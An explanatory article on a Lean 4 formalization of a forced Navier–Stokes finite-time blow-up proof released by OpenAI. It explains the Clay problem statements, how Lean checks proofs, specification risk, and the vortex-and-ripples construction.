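# The Lean 4 formalization of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes blow-up proof

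## What did OpenAI release, and what is a Lean proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth and obeys these equations always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can lose its smoothness when an outside force acts on the fluid. An unreleased OpenAI model had constructed a flow that starts from rest, is driven only by a smooth force, and reaches unbounded speeds within a finite time.

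OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a paper of about 165 pages, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a machine checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a second OpenAI model, formalized and verified the proof in 17 hours, and the code is in OpenAI's public GitHub repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the Lean proof at about 230,000 lines. OpenAI's 56-page companion paper, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, covers fluids without viscosity, and the repository also contains a Lean version of that result.

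A day later, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean code as the part that matters most, because anyone can check it by machine without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. That is roughly right, but the value of the check depends on exactly what the machine checks. Understanding that requires the equations first and then a little Lean.

### The equations

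The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a million dollars for a solution. The official description is Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. At every point x and time t the fluid has a velocity u(x,t), which is an arrow with three components, and a pressure p(x,t), which is a number. For an incompressible fluid the two obey

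```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f
           ∇ · u = 0
```

Term by term:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u · ∇)u is the change that a parcel of fluid undergoes because it travels to a place where the flow is different. River water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch, even if the river looks the same from the bank all day.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
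- ν∆u is the effect of viscosity, the friction between neighbouring bits of fluid that move at different speeds. The positive number ν sets its strength.
- f is the external force, for instance gravity. It may vary from place to place and from moment to moment.

The two terms on the left add up to the acceleration of a parcel of fluid, so the upper line is Newton's second law for a fluid of constant density. The lower line makes the fluid incompressible, so if it is squeezed in one direction, it must stretch in another. A definite problem also requires specifying the velocity at time zero.

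A function is smooth when it has derivatives of every order, which means that the function, its slope, the slope of its slope, and so on have no jumps or corners. For any smooth starting velocity that, for example, dies away at large distances, and with no external force, a smooth solution exists for at least a short time. Fefferman defines the blow-up time as the longest time the solution stays smooth. If that time is finite, the velocity grows without bound as that time approaches. Mathematicians call this loss of smoothness a blow-up or singularity.

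Viscosity works against blow-up by evening out differences in velocity, while the term (u · ∇)u can sharpen them. This term also causes most of the mathematical difficulty, because it multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own derivatives. Mathematicians have long known that smooth unforced flows stay smooth in two dimensions, but in three dimensions they knew this only for sufficiently small initial velocities. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions in a weaker, generalized sense always exist, but he left open whether they stay smooth.

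No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop being a good model where a blow-up occurs. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, points out that the result does not affect the practical uses of the equations.

Blow-up is easy to produce if the force f can be chosen freely. One can take any incompressible flow whose speed goes to infinity, put it into the upper equation with any pressure, and define f as whatever is left over. The equation then holds automatically, but f will normally go to infinity too, which means the fluid has simply been pushed infinitely hard. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes unbounded while f and all its derivatives stay finite through the moment of blow-up. The individual terms that add up to f can grow without bound, provided they cancel.

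OpenAI's main theorem states that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region and a bounded span of time, and a smooth flow that starts from rest at time 0 and continues up to (but excluding) time 1. The flow's kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound, but its top speed becomes unbounded as the time approaches 1. The official problem allows a force in its statements C and D, the two that assert breakdown. Liu records that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge later posted, on 20 November 2026, a proof of blow-up without any force.

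### Theorems as types, proofs as terms

Lean began at Microsoft in 2013, when Leonardo de Moura built it as a tool for checking that software does what it should, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the day after OpenAI's release. Lean is still a programming language, and the way it handles proofs is based on a concept familiar to programmers.

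In many programming languages, each value has a type. The value 7 is a whole number, "seven" is a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that multiplies "seven" by three. Lean extends this to mathematics. A proposition P is itself a type, and a proof of P is a term (an expression) of that type.

A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that every number n has some property is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof that it has the property. A proof that there is a k with some property is a pair, consisting of a particular k and a proof that it has the property. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) give the example of the proposition that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some k. A term of that type is the number 1 together with a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1.

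Checking a proof then means checking a type, which is routine. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this in about 8,000 lines of C++. The rest of the system is for finding terms, and it can use even unreliable methods because a term counts as a proof only if the kernel accepts it. For the same reason, people can trust a proof written by GPT-6 Astra without trusting the model's reasoning.

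### A proof in seven lines

This complete piece of Lean proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. It is close to an example in Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  let ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  let ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
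```

The first line defines n as even if there is a k with n = 2k. Nat is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Prop is the type of propositions. In the theorem, ha and hb are names for the hypotheses that a is even and that b is even. The conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after the colon.

The proof follows the second :=. A proof that a is even is a pair made up of a number r and a proof hr that a = 2 * r. The first "let" line takes that pair apart, and the second does the same for b. The last line builds the same kind of pair for a + b. Its first half is the number r + s, and its second half is a proof that a + b = 2 * (r + s). The instruction rw, short for "rewrite", produces that proof. It replaces a with 2 * r and b with 2 * s, then multiplies out the bracket with a library theorem called Nat.mul_add, which makes the two sides identical.

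Instructions such as `rw`, called tactics, are small programs that run beforehand and produce a finished term. The kernel checks only that term. Here the term is a function that takes two numbers and two proofs of evenness and returns a pair. The kernel works out its type piece by piece. It checks that `r + s` is a natural number, that `Nat.mul_add`, with `2`, `r` and `s` filled in, gives the equation the proof needs, and that the second half of the pair is about the number in the first half. If all the pieces fit, the resulting type matches the one in the theorem, and the kernel accepts the term. If the proof had used `r * s` by mistake, `rw` would have failed, and the kernel would have rejected a handwritten term with the same mistake.

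The definition of `IsEven` and the theorem up to the second `:=` make up the formal statement, which determines what the code proves. The kernel guarantees that the proof fits the statement, but it doesn't check that the statement is the one people wanted. If you change the 2 in the first line to a 3, Lean still accepts the file with no other changes. The theorem is still named `even_plus_even`, but it is now about multiples of three.

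Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk. No kernel can remove it, because the code does not contain the author's intended meaning. Someone who wants to know what Lean has verified in OpenAI's proof can skip nearly all of the 230,000 lines, but must read the formal statement and every definition it uses with some suspicion.

### Mathlib, axioms and sorry

Multiplying out a bracket took one library theorem, but a theorem about fluids needs real numbers, derivatives, integrals and a great deal of other analysis. Most Lean projects take these from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which volunteers write and other people review. At the end of March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Even so, ambitious projects regularly need something it lacks and have to build it first.

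Mathlib also supplies definitions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reproduces a passage of OpenAI's code in which the hypothesis that a function f is smooth is written `ContDiff ℝ ∞ f`, and ContDiff is a Mathlib definition. This reduces specification risk, since many people have used and examined that definition, and OpenAI's model did not invent it for this proof.

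Theorems in Lean rest on earlier theorems, and ultimately on Lean's built-in rules and on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets one combine equivalent objects into one, for example to build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The axiom of choice gives an element of any nonempty type without specifying which one.

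Anyone can add further axioms to Lean, including false ones. *The Math Is Haunted*, a post on the blog overreacted, adds the axiom that 2 = 3. The kernel accepts this because it only checks proofs given the axioms, and anything can be proved from 2 = 3. So a reader of a Lean proof also wants to know which axioms it uses. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists them.

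The keyword `sorry` marks a missing proof. It closes any goal, even 2 = 3, but Lean gives the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". Its proper use is in drafting long proofs. The writer puts `sorry` in every gap, checks that the parts fit together, and then fills the gaps one at a time. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that `sorry` uses a term called `sorryAx`, so `#print axioms` reveals a `sorry` even when it is deep inside a lemma. The usual standard for a finished formalization is therefore that it compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

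### What is in the repository

The README, the front page of the repository, lists two theorems for Navier–Stokes, both stated for every positive viscosity. One concerns a fluid that fills all of space and the other a flow that repeats periodically in space, corresponding respectively to statements C and D of the Clay problem.

The project uses Mathlib and Lean 4.34.0-rc2, a release candidate, meaning a near-final test version. The exact number matters. In Lean's earlier years definitions and theorems from one version could break in the next, and a project of this size is safest on the version its authors used. Once a user has elan, the program that installs Lean, the README gives two commands:

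```
lake exe cache get
lake build
```

Lake is Lean's build tool. The first command downloads a precompiled copy of Mathlib. The second compiles OpenAI's files and checks their proofs with Lean's kernel. A successful build is strong evidence but not conclusive, because a sorry causes only a warning and an added axiom causes none. For a stricter test, the README refers users to Comparator, a tool that checks a solution against a given statement and a list of permitted axioms.

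Much of the code looks like the evenness proof on a larger scale. For example, the theorem `norm_derivativeWord_inverse_le`, which Bastounis and colleagues print in full, takes up 22 lines of a file more than a thousand lines long. Its hypotheses have names such as `hzero`, `hfirst` and `hsecond`. The conclusion, after the colon, bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of those of another. The proof, after `:=`, uses other theorems in the project, much as `even_plus_even` used `Nat.mul_add`.

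The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν set to zero. For these, OpenAI needed no external force. There is a smooth, divergence-free initial velocity on three-dimensional space, zero outside a bounded region, whose flow loses smoothness in finite time. As that time approaches, the velocity gradient becomes unbounded, and the integral over time of the largest local rate of spin in the fluid diverges.

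## What exactly does the Lean theorem say?

OpenAI wrote its two Navier–Stokes theorems to match statements C and D of the Clay problem. Both statements include seemingly minor conditions, and without some of them the ninety-year-old problem becomes a short exercise. Anyone checking whether the Lean version keeps these conditions has to start from the official problem statement.

### Four statements, any one of which would do

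Fefferman asks for a proof of one of these:

- A. On all of space, with no force, every admissible initial velocity leads to a smooth solution that lasts forever.
- B. The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C. On all of space, there are an admissible initial velocity and an admissible force for which no such solution exists.
- D. The same breakdown happens for periodic flows.

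Periodic here means that the flow repeats every unit of length along each of the three axes, so it can be described on the torus R³/Z³. Fefferman offers the periodic versions to avoid problems at infinity. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) evaluates a proof of breakdown by the same procedure as a proof of smoothness.

In full, C takes a viscosity ν > 0 and asserts that there are a smooth, divergence-free initial velocity u° and a smooth force f, defined for all times t ≥ 0, with

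```
|∂ₓ^α u°(x)|        ≤  C_αK  (1 + |x|)^(−K)         for all α, K
|∂ₓ^α ∂ₜ^m f(x,t)|  ≤  C_αmK (1 + |x| + t)^(−K)     for all α, m, K
```

for which no velocity u and pressure p satisfy the equations, start from u°, and also meet two further conditions:

```
u and p are smooth on R³ × [0,∞)
∫ |u(x,t)|² dx < C     for all t ≥ 0
```

In the upper pair, α and m specify the derivative, and K is a rate of decay. A constant must exist for each K, however large, so the initial velocity, the force and all their derivatives must decay faster than any power of the distance, and the force must also decay that fast in time. In the lower pair, the integral is twice the kinetic energy of a fluid of density one, and a single constant C must work for all times.

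OpenAI's data easily meet the conditions in the upper pair. The initial velocity is zero. The force in OpenAI's written proof (for viscosity one) vanishes outside a ball of some radius R and after time 2, so 1 + |x| + t is less than 3 + R wherever the force is nonzero. If a derivative of the force has maximum size M, then M(3 + R)^K works as the constant for that derivative and that K.

D has the same form, but the initial velocity, force and solution are all periodic in space. The initial velocity and force are smooth, and the force fades only in time, since a periodic force cannot fade in space. The solution that must not exist is smooth for all time. D needs no energy condition, because a smooth periodic flow always has finite energy in each cube.

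Fefferman's original text for D required the velocity to be periodic but did not mention the pressure. An erratum at the end of the document adds that the pressure must also be periodic, with p(x + eⱼ, t) = p(x, t), where eⱼ is a step of length 1 along an axis.

### The order of the quantifiers

C and D share a skeleton, which looks like this in Lean notation, with invented names for the two lists of conditions:

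```lean
∀ ν > 0, ∃ u₀ f, GoodData u₀ f ∧
  ¬ ∃ u p, IsSolution ν u₀ f u p
```

In words, the theorem is that for every positive ν there exist an initial velocity u₀ and a force f that satisfy the conditions on the data but for which no u and p solve the problem.

According to the theorem, for every viscosity there are an initial velocity and a force for which no flow and pressure solve the equations and meet all the required conditions. The initial velocity and force can depend on the viscosity.

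In the theorem, "for every viscosity" comes before "there exists a force", so the force may depend on the viscosity. If the order were reversed, the theorem would be that a single force causes blow-up at every viscosity, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes.

Constructing one flow that blows up is not enough to prove the theorem, because a different flow with the same initial velocity and force might stay smooth. The written proof rules this out by showing that any smooth flow of bounded energy with the same initial velocity and force agrees with OpenAI's flow until OpenAI's flow blows up.

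### What the README leaves out

The formal statement is in the repository, and the README directs users to a folder of challenge files for checking it. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, explains that such a file contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, which fixes in advance what must be proved. Rute cautions that the theorem statement itself could be wrong.

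In the README, OpenAI summarizes the whole-space theorem as saying that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth initial velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution both lasts for all time and keeps its kinetic energy below a fixed bound. Its summary of the periodic theorem uses periodic data and forcing and omits the energy condition. OpenAI identifies the two results with C and D. The clause-by-clause reading below is based on the README's wording, not on the Lean code.

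The README's summary of the whole-space theorem omits the decay condition on the initial velocity, and without that condition the statement is trivial to prove. Let the initial velocity be (1, 0, 0) everywhere and let the force be zero. This velocity is smooth and even divergence-free, but its energy is infinite because every cubic metre of an infinite space contributes the same amount. Any solution has to start from this velocity, so no solution has bounded energy at time zero, and "breakdown" follows without any fluid mechanics. The theorem's decay condition rules out this example.

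The README also omits the requirement that the initial velocity be divergence-free. Without it, the prover could choose a velocity that compresses the fluid at some point, such as (exp(−|x|²), 0, 0). The equations require ∇ · u = 0 from time zero onwards, so again no solution would exist, for a reason unrelated to singularities.

None of this suggests that OpenAI's Lean theorem is trivial. The README is a summary, and its explicit reference to C and D brings in the conditions it leaves out. The written proof also doesn't need a loophole, because a fluid at rest and a force of bounded extent satisfy every condition on the data. But the conditions missing from the README are the first ones to look for in the Lean file.

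### Which way an error cuts

Contrary to what most people expect, a non-existence theorem becomes easier to prove if its formal definition of "solution" is too narrow. Some genuine solutions then fail to qualify, so the proof has fewer flows to rule out, and the theorem may fall short of C. If the definition is too broad, the proof has to rule out more candidates than Fefferman asks for, so the theorem, once proved, implies C and more.

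For the data the direction flips. The prover chooses the data, so loose rules make the theorem easier and tight rules make it harder.

| Condition | In the README's wording? | If the Lean statement lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial velocity divergence-free | no | trivial |
| Initial velocity decays (C) | no | trivial |
| Force smooth for all t ≥ 0 | yes | trivial |
| Force decays | no | C trivial, D possibly easier |
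| Solution smooth for all t ≥ 0 | yes | harder |
| Solution has bounded energy (C) | yes | harder |
| Velocity of the solution periodic (D) | implied | harder |
| Pressure of the solution periodic (D) | no | harder |

The third row is trivial because smooth u and p can only balance a smooth force, so a force with a jump rules out smooth solutions. The fourth is trivial for C because a force like (sin x₂, 0, 0), which shears all of space, immediately gives a fluid at rest infinite energy.

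The table covers only missing conditions. Adding or distorting a condition on the solution is a more dangerous mistake, and it can take a change of just one character. If ω replaces ∞ in Mathlib's smoothness condition `ContDiff ℝ ∞ f`, the condition becomes that f is analytic, that is, equal to a power series near every point. Suppose the formal statement asked only that no analytic solution exist. If u and p were analytic, the force computed from them through the equation would be analytic too. But a force that vanishes outside a bounded region cannot be analytic unless it is zero everywhere. So no analytic solution would exist for any fluid under any nonzero force of that kind, and the proof would take only a few lines.

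OpenAI's code uses the right symbol in the lemma about inverse derivatives that Bastounis and colleagues print. That is a good sign about how the model writes code, but the lemma is deep in the proof and is not the formal statement.

### Derivatives and default values

Google DeepMind maintains an independent Lean version of Fefferman's four statements of the Clay problem, written before OpenAI had a proof. It is not the statement OpenAI proved, but it gives a good idea of the choices anyone formalizing C and D has to make.

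Most of these choices arise because every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, including inputs for which mathematicians would call the expression undefined. In those cases Mathlib uses a default, usually zero, which Lean users call a junk value. For example, division by zero gives 0, and the derivative of a function at a corner is 0.

Lean's convention of setting a derivative to 0 where none exists makes proofs easier to write, but it also makes theorem statements easier to get wrong. The divergence of a velocity field is a sum of derivatives, so a field with no derivatives anywhere has divergence 0 in Lean and counts as incompressible. The DeepMind file includes a note about this junk value. Separately requiring both the initial velocity and the solution to be smooth fixes the problem, because all the derivatives of a smooth field exist and the default is never used.

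Fefferman's flows begin at time zero, but a Lean function of a real variable also has values at negative times. These values have no physical meaning, yet an ordinary derivative at t = 0 would depend on them. DeepMind's version therefore uses `derivWithin`, which takes the derivative relative to a given set, here the closed half-line t ≥ 0. The smoothness condition for u and p refers to the same half-line, so it includes t = 0, as Fefferman requires.

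Fefferman states the decay condition on the force by bounding each partial derivative separately, while the Lean version bounds the size of the whole m-th derivative in space and time together. The two conditions are equivalent because the whole derivative is built from the partial ones, so a bound on either gives a bound on the other, up to a constant.

Some differences between formal versions are only notation. In DeepMind's file, the velocity is a function of position and then time, written `v x t`. In OpenAI's code, as quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, it is a function of a pair with time first, written `u (t, x)`.

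### A flow with infinite energy that Lean would count as zero

The default value for integrals is the one most likely to cause trouble in C. When a function is not integrable, for instance because the integral is infinite, Lean's usual integral returns 0. Consider the flow

```
u(x,t) = (t, 0, 0)        p(x,t) = −x₁        f = 0
```

The fluid fills all of space, starts at rest, and then accelerates in the x₁ direction. This flow satisfies the equations because the acceleration ∂u/∂t and the pressure term −∇p both equal (1, 0, 0). The remaining terms vanish, since the velocity is the same everywhere. The pressure falls at a constant rate along the entire x₁ axis, which pushes all the fluid in that direction.

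The velocity squared is t² at every point, so the energy is infinite at every time after zero, and Fefferman's energy condition excludes the flow. But if the Lean condition is only "the integral of |u|² is less than C for all t ≥ 0", the flow satisfies it with C = 1. The integral is 0 at t = 0, and at every later time Lean also returns 0 because t² is not integrable over all of space.

This mistake would be serious for statement A, because a prover could offer an infinite-energy flow as the smooth solution that A requires. It makes the formal version of C harder to prove, because the definition of a solution is too broad and the prover must exclude infinite-energy flows as well as the legitimate ones. A machine-checked proof of that version would therefore still imply C.

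Such a proof would probably have to differ from OpenAI's written proof, which relies on the uniqueness of finite-energy solutions. The flow above shows that uniqueness fails once infinite energy is allowed, because a fluid that starts at rest with no force on it could either stay at rest or accelerate forever. When a force does act, a uniform flow of this kind could carry the fluid past the region where the force is applied and perhaps avoid the singularity.

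DeepMind's version prevents the problem with two separate conditions. One uses Mathlib's `MemLp` with exponent 2, which requires the velocity to be square-integrable at each time, and the other bounds the energy by a single constant. OpenAI's code pairs conditions in the same way in a lemma on pressure that Bastounis and colleagues reproduce. The lemma requires the difference u − v between two solutions to satisfy `MemLp` and also bounds its size by a number M₀. So GPT-6 Astra handled the default correctly inside the proof.

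### Why D needs a periodic pressure

The accelerating flow also explains Fefferman's erratum. On the torus, its velocity (t, 0, 0) is periodic because it is the same everywhere. The velocity is also smooth, and its energy in a unit cube is t², which is finite at each time. The flow would therefore be a valid solution under the original wording of D. Only its pressure, −x₁, is not periodic, since it drops by 1 whenever x₁ increases by 1.

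OpenAI's written proof depends on excluding such flows. To show that a periodic competitor agrees with the constructed flow, the proof subtracts one from the other, multiplies the equation for the difference by the difference itself, and integrates over one cube. The pressure contributions from opposite faces of the cube cancel if both pressures are periodic, but not if one of them has a steady slope.

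The erratum attaches the new condition, that the pressure be periodic, to the equation for the initial velocity and the force. DeepMind's version attaches it to the solution, where it belongs, since the pressure is part of the solution. The README doesn't mention the condition, but OpenAI's theorem implies the corrected D either way. If the formal statement requires periodic pressure, it matches the corrected D. If it doesn't, it rules out every flow that D does and more.

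In C, Fefferman requires the pressure to be smooth but puts no limit on its growth at large distances. A formal statement that also required the pressure to decay would be too narrow, so a careful reader would check for that too. The uniqueness argument in the written proof also puts no growth condition on the competing solution's pressure.

Confidence in OpenAI's Lean statement depends partly on who has read it. Timothy Chow, a participant in Rute's discussion, argued that a referee will find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, but that a famous open problem is easier to check. C and D have a fixed public text, and comparing the Lean statement with it involves about a page of conditions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), written in the weeks after the release, still listed the match between the Lean statement and the mathematical claim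 as part of the unfinished review. Bastounis and colleagues criticize how the Lean proof relates to the written one, but accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

### One viscosity gives all of them

Both Lean theorems begin with "for every positive viscosity", which sounds like infinitely many results. In fact a proof for ν = 1 is enough. Take a flow u with pressure p and force f that solves the equations at viscosity one, and define

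```
u_ν(x,t) = ν  u(x, νt)
p_ν(x,t) = ν² p(x, νt)
f_ν(x,t) = ν² f(x, νt)
```

This plays the same flow at ν times the speed. Each term of the equation for u_ν is then ν² times the corresponding term for u at time νt:

```
∂u_ν/∂t         =  ν · ν ∂u/∂t       =  ν² ∂u/∂t
(u_ν · ∇)u_ν    =  ν · ν (u · ∇)u    =  ν² (u · ∇)u
∇p_ν            =  ν² ∇p
ν ∆u_ν          =  ν · ν ∆u          =  ν² ∆u
```

In the top line, one factor of ν comes from the definition of u_ν and the other from the chain rule, because the time variable is νt. In the bottom line, the second factor is the new viscosity. The force f_ν also has a factor of ν², so the equation holds with viscosity ν. For ν = 1/10, the fluid moves at a tenth of the speed, the force is a hundredth as strong, and a singularity at time 1 occurs at time 10 instead.

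Transferring a non-existence theorem also requires the reverse rescaling, from viscosity ν to viscosity one. Suppose there were a global smooth solution v at viscosity ν with the force f_ν. Then v(x, t/ν)/ν, with the pressure rescaled in time the same way and divided by ν², would be a global smooth solution at viscosity one with the force f, which the theorem for viscosity one rules out. The rescaling multiplies the energy by a constant, so bounded energy stays bounded, and the decay conditions still hold with different constants.

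The written proof uses a different rescaling, which leaves time alone and stretches space:

```
u_ν(x,t) = √ν u(x/√ν, t)     p_ν(x,t) = ν p(x/√ν, t)     f_ν(x,t) = √ν f(x/√ν, t)
```

Here the singularity stays at time 1 for every viscosity ν, and the region containing the flow scales by a factor of √ν. But a flow with period 1 then becomes one with period √ν, which no longer fits D.

OpenAI avoids this problem by treating the periodic case last. For a given viscosity, it takes the whole-space flow, which occupies a bounded region, and shrinks it to fit inside a unit cube. For any λ > 1, the shrunken flow λu(λx, λ²(t − t₀)) has the same viscosity, and setting t₀ = 1 − 1/λ² keeps its singularity at time 1. Placing a copy in every cube gives a periodic flow. The copies never touch, so they don't interact through the nonlinear term (u · ∇)u. Stretching time would also have worked, directly on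 the torus, because it leaves the period unchanged.

Neither rescaling reaches ν = 0, so the Euler equations needed a separate theorem. As ν goes to zero, the blow-up time of the time-stretched flow goes to infinity, and the space-stretched flow goes to zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem described in the README is weaker than the main theorem of the written proof. The README mentions only that no global smooth solution exists, and leaves out the particular flow that blows up. Some of the missing detail follows from standard theory, because a smooth solution that cannot continue forever must reach unbounded speeds. But C does not imply that the flow starts from rest or that it blows up at time 1.

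The theorem also concerns forces chosen to make the fluid break down. Such a force can exist even if almost every force is harmless, and C implies nothing about how often a fluid would break down under forces that occur in nature.

The larger gap concerns flows with no force. C is weaker than the negation of A. If A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, so C is true with f = 0, which is an admissible force. But A and C could both be true, if unforced flows always stay smooth and a well-chosen force can make a flow break down. B and D are related in the same way.

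OpenAI's construction cannot avoid this by letting the force shrink to zero, because its fluid starts from rest, and without a force a finite-energy fluid at rest stays at rest. So the theorem leaves A and B undecided. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most people mean the unforced versions when they say "the Navier–Stokes problem". Specialists distinguished the forced and unforced problems from the beginning. In the same month as OpenAI's release, *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposed criteria for a search for unforced blow-up. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), from the same month, described the Lean release as forced breakdown for Navier–Stokes, on all of space and on the torus, together with an unforced singularity for Euler.

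The theorem also does not predict that water or air will do anything unusual. Its fluid is a continuous substance of constant density, with no molecules and no limit on its speed. A real liquid would start to compress noticeably as its speed approached the speed of sound, and the condition ∇ · u = 0 would then no longer hold. OpenAI notes in its announcement that continuing past the singularity would require following the individual particles.

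## How does the fluid argument lead to that theorem in Lean?

Lean defines "not P" as "P implies a contradiction". A proof of statement C therefore ends in a function that takes a supposed global smooth solution with bounded energy and returns a contradiction.

In its written proof, OpenAI constructs a flow that blows up at time 1 and shows that any competing solution agrees with it until then. The supposed global solution would therefore have to be smooth at time 1 and unbounded just before it, which is a contradiction. The construction takes up roughly 130 of the paper's 165 pages, and the uniqueness argument fewer than three. Both are for viscosity one, since rescaling gives the other viscosities.

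### A vortex that shrinks to a point

The constructed flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Near the axis, fluid spirals inwards and leaves upwards and downwards. A parcel of fluid keeps its angular momentum unless a torque acts on it, so it circles the axis faster as it moves inwards. Viscosity carries angular momentum back out, but the vortex speeds up because the inflow brings it in faster.

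Write τ = 1 − t for the time remaining. Up to constant factors, OpenAI gives the core of the vortex these dimensions:

```
radius                              τ^(1/2)
height                              τ^(1/2 − h)
speed around and along the axis     τ^(−1/2 − h)
speed towards the axis              at most τ^(−1/2)
```

Here h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The speeds go to infinity, but the core's volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows, so its kinetic energy, about τ^(3/2 − h) · τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h), goes to zero.

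In its announcement, OpenAI compares the core to spaghetti, which is right in the limit, but the core becomes slender very slowly. Its ratio of height to radius grows like τ^(−h), where τ is the remaining time. Since h is below 1/100, the ratio grows tenfold only when τ shrinks by a factor of more than 10^100.

Without this slight stretching, the core would keep exactly the same shape as it shrank. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) recalls that mathematicians had already excluded many such flows in the unforced case. A positive h also makes viscosity along the axis weaker than viscosity across it by a factor of τ^(2h), so OpenAI can first leave out the axial part and then restore it through a series of corrections.

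### Why choosing the force afterwards is not cheating

Since OpenAI defines the force as whatever the equations leave over, the difficulty is keeping it smooth. The sizes of some of the terms in the core show how much has to cancel:

```
∂u/∂t       τ^(−1/2 − h) / τ                              =  τ^(−3/2 − h)
u_z ∂u/∂z   τ^(−1/2 − h) · τ^(−1/2 − h) / τ^(1/2 − h)     =  τ^(−3/2 − h)
∂²u/∂r²     τ^(−1/2 − h) / τ                              =  τ^(−3/2 − h)
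```

When a millionth of a time unit remains before the blow-up, the acceleration at a fixed point, the transport along the axis and the viscosity across it are each around a billion, ignoring constants. The sum of these three terms and the remaining ones must stay finite, and so must every derivative of that sum.

In the core, OpenAI chooses the shape of the vortex so that the leading terms cancel. Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at larger radii, and its speed evolves by viscous diffusion. This outer flow solves the equations exactly with no force. Joining the core to the outer flow leaves an imbalance of size τ^(−3/2 − h) in the ring-shaped region between them, which OpenAI calls the annulus. If the external force supplied this imbalance, the force would become infinite at time 1.

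Earlier constructions failed at a similar point. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built singular flows from infinitely many layers, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Each layer had a smooth force, but the sum could fail to be smooth. According to OpenAI's Euler paper, the force in one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's results has one derivative and slightly less than half of another, in the sense of fractional smoothness. The Clay problem requires derivatives of every order.

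### Ripples that carry momentum

OpenAI cancels the imbalance by adding rapid ripples to the flow in the annulus. Suppose a ripple's outward velocity and its velocity around the axis are both a·cos φ, where the phase φ runs through many cycles. Each velocity averages to zero, but their product, a²·cos² φ, averages to a²/2. Fluid moving outwards carries more angular momentum than average and fluid moving inwards carries less, so the ripple transports angular momentum outwards. Where this transport varies with radius, it acts on the main flow like a force, although it comes entirely from the fluid's own motion through the term (u · ∇)u.

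The ripples' speed is τ^(−1/2 − h/2), a little less than the main flow's. Squaring the ripples' speed and dividing by the radius of the core gives τ^(−1 − h) / τ^(1/2) = τ^(−3/2 − h), which matches the size of the imbalance.

A squared amplitude can't be negative, so ripples can transport momentum only in certain directions. OpenAI uses two families of ripples that carry angular and axial momentum in different proportions. If arrows v₁ and v₂ represent these proportions, the ripples can supply c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ with c₁ and c₂ positive, which is exactly the wedge between the two arrows. The transport the vortex needs must lie inside this wedge throughout the annulus, and a large part of the construction is shaping a vortex that meets this condition. Lei and Ren's Part I is a readable account of the background vortex alone, and at about 180 pages it is longer than OpenAI's whole paper.

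The external force starts each ripple with an exponentially small push. The ripple then grows by taking energy from the shear, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. The shear also gradually shortens the ripple's wavelength, and because viscosity damps shorter waves more strongly, the ripple eventually dies out. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a separate account of this half of the construction.

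### Infinitely many corrections

The first ripples cancel only the leading part of the imbalance. The remainder is smaller but can still become infinite at time 1, so OpenAI corrects it in cycles. Each cycle adjusts the ripples, the average flow, the pressure and a few integrals over the radius, then recalculates the remainder. One cycle reduces the remainder by a factor of about τ^(h/10). Since h is below 1/100, gaining one power of τ takes more than a thousand cycles.

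OpenAI proves by induction that every cycle preserves the conditions the next one needs, and then sums infinitely many corrections, which a numerical simulation could not do. Near the singularity, the final remainder and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of τ.

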